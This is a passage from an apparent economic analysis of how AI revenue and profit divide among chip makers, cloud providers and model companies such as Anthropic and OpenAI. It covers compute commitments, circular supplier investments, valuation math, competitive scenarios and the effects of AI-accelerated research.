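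The $441 billion figure comes from Tully, and the $475 billion and $750 billion figures come from Kahn. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also arrived at $750 billion from a leaked draft, but included up to $150 billion for deals still under negotiation. Mowshowitz's "roughly $800b" is a round number between the draft's total and the later totals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found at least $269 billion owed to the three large cloud companies in the first public version of the filing. The amount had grown to $276 billion a week later.

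The most complete total for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It excludes contracts with no fixed price, which Anthropic estimated in early November could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $214 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total came from contracts that Anthropic could end, or that would begin only if certain conditions were met. That left about $680 billion in firm commitments.

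About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. In the year to September 2027, $70.7 billion is due, nearly twice what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

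### Three estimates of who gets what

Three estimates from the financial industry seem to contradict each other. The bank Barclays calculated in August 2026 that cloud companies receive $35 to $40 of every $100 in revenue that model companies earn. Apoorv Agrawal, an investor who has backed OpenAI, estimates that about 75% of AI revenue goes to chips. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz finds that most of the gross profit goes to applications, cloud computing and inference.

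All three could describe the same industry. Suppose customers pay model companies $100 in a year, and the model companies pay $38 of it to cloud companies. The cloud companies spend $8 on electricity and staff and use up $20 worth of chips bought in earlier years, which leaves a profit of $10. Because they expect far more demand later, they buy another $400 worth of chips.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result in the example |
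|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Share of model companies' revenue that goes to cloud companies | 38% |
| Agrawal | Chips' share of the revenue of all layers | $400 of $538, or 74% |
| Tunguz | Gross profit before depreciation of chips | Cloud companies keep $30, not $10 |

The $400 is realistic, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was about four times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of Nvidia's chips went to other users, such as Meta, which runs AI in its own apps. But much of the money Nvidia receives today comes from companies investing for future demand, and customers have not yet paid for the AI those chips will produce.

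Agrawal's figure is therefore a good guide to who is receiving money now, but a weaker guide to how the industry would divide customers' payments if cloud companies bought only enough chips to replace old ones. In the example, they would then buy $20 of chips a year, and the chip companies' share of revenue would fall from 74% to 13%.

Tunguz's estimate makes cloud companies look more profitable than they are, because their largest cost is chips, which they record as depreciation. It also depends on an assumed gross margin for application companies, most of which publish no accounts. Halving that margin would halve their estimated gross profit. Exponential View estimated Cursor's gross margin at 40%.

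Barclays tracks customers' money most directly, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that Barclays' figure of $35 to $40 covers only part of what model companies spend on computing. Anthropic spent $58 of every $100 on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Both figures can be right if 60% to 70% of that $58 went to cloud companies and the rest to others. Cloud companies also collect marketplace fees, which Anthropic records separately.

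### Why profits from a building boom can disappear

Chip sales depend mainly on how fast AI use is growing. Suppose cloud companies have 100 chips and replace a fifth of them each year. If use grows by 50%, they buy 70 chips, 50 to expand and 20 as replacements. The next year they start with 150 chips, but use grows by only 10%, so they buy 45 chips, 15 to expand and 30 as replacements.

| | First year | Second year |
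|---|---|---|
| Chips in use at the start | 100 | 150 |
| Growth in use | 50% | 10% |
| Chips bought for growth | 50 | 15 |
| Chips bought as replacements | 20 | 30 |
| Total bought | 70 | 45 |

Chip sales fall by 36% in the second year even though AI use keeps growing. Prices may fall too, since customers no longer have to compete for scarce chips. Faster chips would further reduce the number needed.

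Chip companies have been through such slumps recently. SK Hynix, which earned 47 trillion won in 2025, had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, when demand for memory was weak. Nvidia's net income more than halved in its financial year to January 2023, after sales of gaming chips dropped, and its gross margin was 57%. Nvidia's business is now much larger and depends on different customers, so these slumps show only that high chip margins can disappear within a year or two.

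Long contracts partly protect the cloud companies, because Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon the agreed minimum even if it uses less. But many of Anthropic's own customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, according to Kahn. If customers left, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers, but it might not be able to pay them.

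Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible, so that it can still meet its commitments if demand is lower than expected. He added that it can't wait to see how demand develops, because data centres take years to arrange and a company with too little capacity would lose customers to its competitors.

Some suppliers have much less protection. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the advisory firm capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus describes a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. At that rate, Anthropic's payments would have made up about half of the $7.56 billion in revenue that SpaceX's AI business reported for the third quarter of 2026.

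### When a supplier invests in its customer

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, sell its models and use them in their own businesses. They also own shares in Anthropic and sell competing AI. Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When a supplier invests in a customer that buys from it, the supplier's sales can look stronger than demand from outside customers would justify.

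Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a model company, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and, at a 30% margin, $3 billion of profit, even though no outside customer has paid anything. It also lists its shares in the model company as an asset worth $10 billion. The investment will have been a good one if the model company later succeeds, but if it fails, the shares become worthless and the cloud company has in effect given away computing that cost it $7 billion to provide.

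Real deals have linked investment and purchases in this way. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. AllMind builds products on Anthropic's models. The investment could have covered at most half of the purchases, so the rest had to come from customers or other investors.

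Suppliers can also lend money or guarantee debt. Capefearadvisors describes a separate company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply the chips, guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. Broadcom can report its sales as usual, but if Anthropic stopped paying for the lease, Broadcom could have to repay much of the money borrowed to buy the chips.

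Changes in the value of these investments also affect reported profits. Amazon's net income of $21.2 billion for the third quarter of 2025 included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the same quarter, but a reorganisation of OpenAI gave it a gain of $7.6 billion in the next. A rise in Anthropic's value can even appear as a loss in Anthropic's own accounts and a gain in the accounts of an investor that holds its convertible notes. Operating profit excludes these gains and losses, which don't come from selling AI, so it is a better guide than net income to what cloud companies earn from customers.

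Nvidia's net income may include similar gains. In the quarter to July 2026 it was $59.7 billion, or 94% of operating income. If Nvidia paid tax at 16%, it must also have had about $7 billion of other income, probably including gains on investments. In the following quarter net income was 84% of operating income, as expected from a 16% tax rate alone.

Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so customers' payments covered its spending on computing. Circular deals therefore don't explain most of its recent computing spending. OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its revenue covered less than half of its adjusted costs in the third quarter, and if investors stopped making up the difference, it would have to spend less on computing or earn much more from customers.

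## What would have to be true for model companies to keep the profits?

Model companies would have to grow fast for another decade, charge well above their costs, and keep doing so for many years after that. Peterson calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion a year by the tenth year to justify their spring 2026 valuations, or $733 billion on more generous assumptions. In the third quarter of 2026, their combined revenue was running at about $108 billion a year.

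### Working backwards from a valuation

Peterson takes the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic as given and looks for the revenue that would justify them. This reverses a common method, which is to forecast the cash a company will produce and work out what that cash is worth today. The valuations are $852 billion for OpenAI, from its March 2026 funding round, and $965 billion for Anthropic, from its May round.

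1. Start with annual sales of $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, and assume they grow by the same percentage every year for ten years.
2. Multiply each year's sales by a cash margin, the share left after running costs, taxes and investment, including the training of new models. The margin starts at −10% and rises steadily to its mature level in year ten.
3. Reduce each year's cash to its value today, using the annual return investors require. At 15%, $100 due in ten years is worth $25 now. At 10%, it is worth $39.
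4. Add the value of all the cash after year ten, assuming that it grows by 2% a year forever.
5. Adjust the growth rate until the total equals the price.

As an equation:

*P* = Σ [*R*ₜ × *m*ₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ] + *R*₁₀ × *m*₁₀ × (1 + *g*) ÷ [(*r* − *g*) × (1 + *r*)¹⁰]

*P* is the price, *R*ₜ is revenue in year *t*, *m*ₜ is the cash margin, *r* is the required return and *g* is growth after year ten. The Σ adds up years one to ten, and the last term covers all later years. Peterson's full version also multiplies the price and the last term by separate factors, both set to 1 in the main case.

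| Required return and mature margin | OpenAI, year ten | Anthropic, year ten | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% (main case) | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% and 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% and 25% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% and 40% (generous case) | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion | $0.73 trillion |
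| Main case, with cash after year ten counted at half | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion | $4.56 trillion |

In the main case, each company would sell more in a year than any company does today. Each would also generate at least $330 billion of cash a year, compared with Nvidia's annualized profit of $261 billion in its latest quarter.

About three quarters of the value in the main case comes from cash earned after year ten, so the required return matters a lot, and the total rises sharply when investors count that later cash at half its value. A model company that led the market for ten years and then lost its pricing power would not have been worth its 2026 price.

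Early sales growth matters much less. In the main case, OpenAI needs about $36 billion in revenue in the first year and Anthropic needs about $66 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, both were selling at slightly higher annual rates. But Peterson finds that doubling the starting sales lowers the year-ten requirement by only 2% to 3%.

The margin is harder to judge. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.4 billion more than it spent on buildings and equipment, about 21% of revenue. That is close to the 25% in the main case, but it overstates the company's profitability because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and uses machines that its suppliers bought. A 40% margin would be exceptional. Peterson puts the comparable figure at 34.5% for ServiceNow, a successful subscription software company, and 15.6% for the consultancy Accenture.

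OpenAI has much further to go. In the main case, it produces $14.6 billion of cash over its first five years, but a private OpenAI forecast reported by the *Financial Times* showed it using up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Losses of that size would raise OpenAI's year-ten requirement from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

Investors have since paid even more. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). OpenAI raised $11 billion that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). It had first sought a $1.4 trillion valuation (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

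Peterson also ran the calculation for several higher prices. Interpolating between those results gives the combined year-ten revenue implied by the November valuations, which is about $4.3 trillion in the main case and $1.1 trillion in the generous one. Anthropic's share price also reflects roughly $200 billion of cash the company already holds. Subtracting that cash would lower the revenue Anthropic needs by about a seventh.

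Private valuations can be misleading because some investors get shares with extra protection and others also sell computing to the company. Anthropic's valuation now comes from a public market. OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until next year, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*.

### How much of the world's AI spending is that?

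Peterson compares the spring requirements with three guesses at what customers might spend on AI software and services in 2036. The table shows the share of that spending that OpenAI and Anthropic together would need.

| Customers' spending in 2036 | Main case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

For scale, Peterson cites the research firm Gartner's forecast of about $1 trillion for 2026, though that figure may count some payments twice.

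These shares are harder to reach than they look because application companies keep part of what customers spend. In the estimate for Cursor, about 60% of the customer's payment went to a model company. If that held for the whole $5 trillion, model companies would receive $3 trillion. In the main case, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 93% of that, leaving 7% for Google, Meta and everyone else. In the generous case, the two would need about a quarter, which is far more plausible. Both also sell their own applications, which lets them keep the whole payment.

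Subscriptions alone would not bring model companies enough revenue. By OpenAI's count, over 50 million consumers and 9 million business users had paid subscriptions in February 2026. Peterson supposes that these numbers grow to 200 million consumers paying an average of $12 a month and 100 million business users paying $20, which would bring in $52.8 billion a year. OpenAI would still need $295 billion from customers who pay for usage through the API in the generous case, and $1.27 trillion in the main case. That much usage would have to come mostly from businesses giving large amounts of work to AI agents.

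### Advertising, services, royalties and ownership stakes

Model companies might also earn money in other ways, so Peterson searched 61 public documents for signs of them.

OpenAI's trial of advertising in ChatGPT is the most developed. Meta's advertising revenue was running at about $237 billion a year in mid-2026. If OpenAI built a business that size, that business would supply about a third of the combined revenue in the generous case but only 8% in the main case.

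Both companies are also moving into services, installing AI and redesigning customers' work around it. In December 2025 OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT businesses, and in May 2026 it announced a deployment company that it controls. Outside investors in that company will reportedly get a minimum return of 17.5%, which leaves less for OpenAI. Anthropic has reportedly committed about $300 million to a services venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Accenture, one of the largest services companies of this kind, produced $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what either model company would need each year in the main case.

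Royalties could be very profitable for model companies because somebody else makes and sells the product, but there is little sign of them so far. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments that Ginkgo Bioworks ran in its automated laboratory, and the work cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on that work, but neither company has said whether OpenAI gets a share.

A model company that negotiated a 5% royalty on a drug with sales of $5 billion a year would receive $250 million a year, almost all of it profit. But it would need 28 such drugs to supply 1% of the two companies' combined cash in the main case. A company that develops its own drugs keeps more of the revenue but has to pay for the trials. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun out, is trying this, and Anthropic has bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio.

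An ownership stake pays off only if the other business makes a profit or finds a buyer. The customers with the most to gain from AI may also decide to build their own models. The robot maker Figure stopped using OpenAI's models in 2025 because it needed models adapted closely to its machines. Ginkgo, by contrast, could use GPT-5 as an outside service because the model only had to send instructions to a laboratory.

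### Four ways the market could settle

How much model companies can charge depends largely on how many rivals can offer equally good models. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) sorts the possible outcomes by whether models become interchangeable and whether building a competitive one stays expensive. Gahntz is a fellow at Mozilla, which supports open models, and writes mainly for European policymakers.

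| Scenario | Interchangeable? | Expensive to build? | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Application companies and whoever controls access to customers |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | Yes | Owners of computing infrastructure, with an opening for application companies |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | No | Companies with private data and deep knowledge of one industry |
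| Big AI | No | Yes | The leading model companies and the technology giants |

The first two are named after generic drugs, which many manufacturers can make once a patent expires, and crude oil, which is much the same whoever pumps it but is expensive to extract. Gahntz concludes that only Big AI supports the current valuations of the leading model companies.

Different scenarios may hold for different kinds of work. Translation and simple customer questions already look like Generic AI, because many cheap models do them well. Coding looks more like Big AI, because programmers still pay heavily for Anthropic's models when much cheaper ones are available. The valuations therefore depend on how much work is like coding in this respect, and how long it stays that way.

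Gahntz also says that suppliers of chips and computing win in every scenario. That is likely for their sales but less certain for their profits. If good models became much cheaper to train and run, as in the Generic AI scenario, cloud companies could find they had bought too many chips. Chip suppliers can lose money too, as the memory maker SK Hynix did as recently as 2023.

A crash could move the market from one scenario to another. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a collapse like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals. The surviving model companies might then charge more and keep large profits, but much of the money might go to people who bought shares after the crash.

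### What could keep rivals out

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, made an early attempt in 2024 to apply Teece's theory to generative AI. They thought patents would protect models poorly. Google researchers had published the basic design of modern language models, the transformer, in 2017. Secrecy and practical skill would help more, but less so as engineers changed jobs. Lasting protection would have to come from scarce assets that a newcomer also needs, and they listed six:

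- computing for training
- the systems that deliver answers to customers
- procedures for safety and governance
- benchmarks and other ways of measuring quality
- large amounts of data that are not public
- feedback from users, which improves the model and attracts more users

They predicted that a few large companies would control the models and that newcomers would mostly build applications, as on smartphones. Publishing a technology would not prevent this. The patents on some forms of synthetic insulin, for example, ran out more than twenty years ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market. They suggested that the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant, meaning Meta, that gave its models away to hurt its competitors.

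They were right that a few companies would take most of the money. They did not foresee how well newcomers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would do at building models, or that Chinese companies would become the main source of open ones.

Model companies might not keep the profit even if their market is highly concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, the first asset on the list, from companies that sell competing models. In Teece's terms, the owner of the scarce asset can take much of the gain.

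In the theory of Xu and colleagues, customers' experience with a particular model makes them reluctant to leave, which may also protect model companies. But an extension of the theory shows that this protection weakens when customers can use what they have learned with a rival's model. Tests, instructions and software that work with any model therefore make it harder for the developer to raise prices later.

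### The most a monopolist could charge

Even a company with no serious rivals could not take all the value of AI, because customers could go on doing the work without AI. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study this limit in a theoretical model where a single foreign company supplies AI to a country's businesses.

In a simplified example, an insurer can process a batch of claims with clerks for $100, or with AI for $40 of other costs plus the AI company's fee. It will pay a fee of up to $60. If many employers replace their clerks, the clerks have to compete for other jobs and their wages fall. Once the insurer can hire people to do the batch for $80, it will pay an AI fee of at most $40. Competition from displaced workers therefore limits what the AI company can charge.

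The seller can charge for each use, for access, or both. Usage fees raise its customers' costs, and so the prices they charge. A fixed access fee keeps some businesses from starting, so consumers have fewer products to choose from. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically uses both fees and charges as much as it can without customers giving up AI. If a government caps one fee, the seller raises the other.

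The theory leaves out competition between AI companies, which would push fees down further. It also shows that high fees give customers less reason to adopt AI, because the company takes more of their gain, so they may never spend the $5 trillion. This effect is easy to miss in Peterson's market shares.

### Did open-weight models end pricing power?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) argues that model companies have already lost. It says that free models "dissolved the API rent", the extra that OpenAI and Anthropic could charge while nobody else had comparable models.

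Its main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests at a reported training cost of under $6 million. If anyone can train a good model cheaply and give it away, competition will push the price of AI down to the cost of running it, and the leaders will have gained no advantage from the billions they spent on training. Grogan expects the profit to go to companies with private data, systems that work reliably inside large organisations, and customers' trust. Cloud companies should also do well, because moving huge amounts of data to another cloud is slow and expensive, whereas a customer can switch models in an afternoon.

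*The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026) similarly argues that new leading models become commodities within months, and that lasting wealth will therefore go to scarce positions elsewhere in the economy.

Anthropic's accounts since March do not fit the prediction that competition would push prices down to the cost of running the models. If it had, that cost would take up nearly all of Anthropic's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, all computing, including research, took only 58% of revenue, which had more than tripled since the first quarter. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, written from Mozilla's point of view, reports that open models had plenty of users by then but brought in little of the money.

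Grogan also compared funding rounds to a game of hot potato that would end when model companies went public and investors judged them on their actual business. When Anthropic went public, investors valued it at nearly four times its February valuation of $380 billion. They may turn out to be wrong, but so far they have not lowered its valuation as Grogan expected.

The DeepSeek figure also understates what the model cost to develop, because it covers only the final training and not the research and failed experiments that came first. Matching a leader's model is usually cheaper than being first to build it.

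Grogan was probably wrong about 2026 but could still be right about the 2030s. Three good quarters of sales at one company are too little evidence to judge the years after 2036. Computing was scarce in 2026, and a shortage lets even sellers of similar products charge more than their costs. Anthropic had already begun charging less for new models. OpenAI had cut its prices sharply, and its losses still exceeded its revenue.

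### If AI does the research

If the company with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, a small lead could grow instead of fading as Intel's and SeaLand's did. None of the precedents in this debate, including Linux and popular apps, built its own successor, but AI may come close to doing so. Peterson notes that OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher a business goal, and that Anthropic's models write a substantial part of the company's own code.

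Suppose the leader's model scores 110 on some open-ended scale of ability and its rival's scores 100.

| | Leader | Rival | Time for the rival to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 110 | 100 | 2 months |
| In two years, if both improve by 5% a month | 355 | 323 | 2 months |
| In two years, if the leader improves by 6% and the rival by 5% | 445 | 323 | 6.6 months |

In the second row, both companies' research has sped up equally. The gap in ability has more than tripled, but the rival is still only two months behind. In the third row, the leader's better model lets it improve slightly faster than the rival, so the number of months between them grows too. A lasting advantage needs something like this difference in the rate of improvement.

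Economies of scale could also help a model company keep the profits. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find that these are large in building models and warn that the market could tip towards one company. With much more powerful AI, they add, the winner could gain political as well as economic power. A company that far ahead could find Peterson's requirements easy to meet, since faster research might both create new uses for AI and cut the cost of supplying it.

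But rivals can benefit from the same tools. If the leader sells its best model, they can use it to write code, plan experiments or, as some Chinese developers did, copy its answers. The leader can keep the model to itself, but then it gives up the revenue. Companies that are behind can also use their own capable models to speed up their research. In Nagle and Yue's data, the time open models needed to match the best closed ones halved between early 2024 and early 2025, when programmers were already using AI.

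Faster research may also make other resources scarce. If AI can propose a thousand promising experiments a day, a company still needs chips to run them, and chip and cloud companies can charge for that. A new drug still has to go through trials and be manufactured.

Lower costs raise a model company's profit only if it can hold its prices. Suppose a company charges $10 for a task, and better AI cuts its cost of supplying that task from $4 to $1. If it has no close rival, it can keep charging $10 and make $9 instead of $6. If a second company cuts its costs by the same amount a few months later, competition might bring the price down to $2, saving customers $8 per task.
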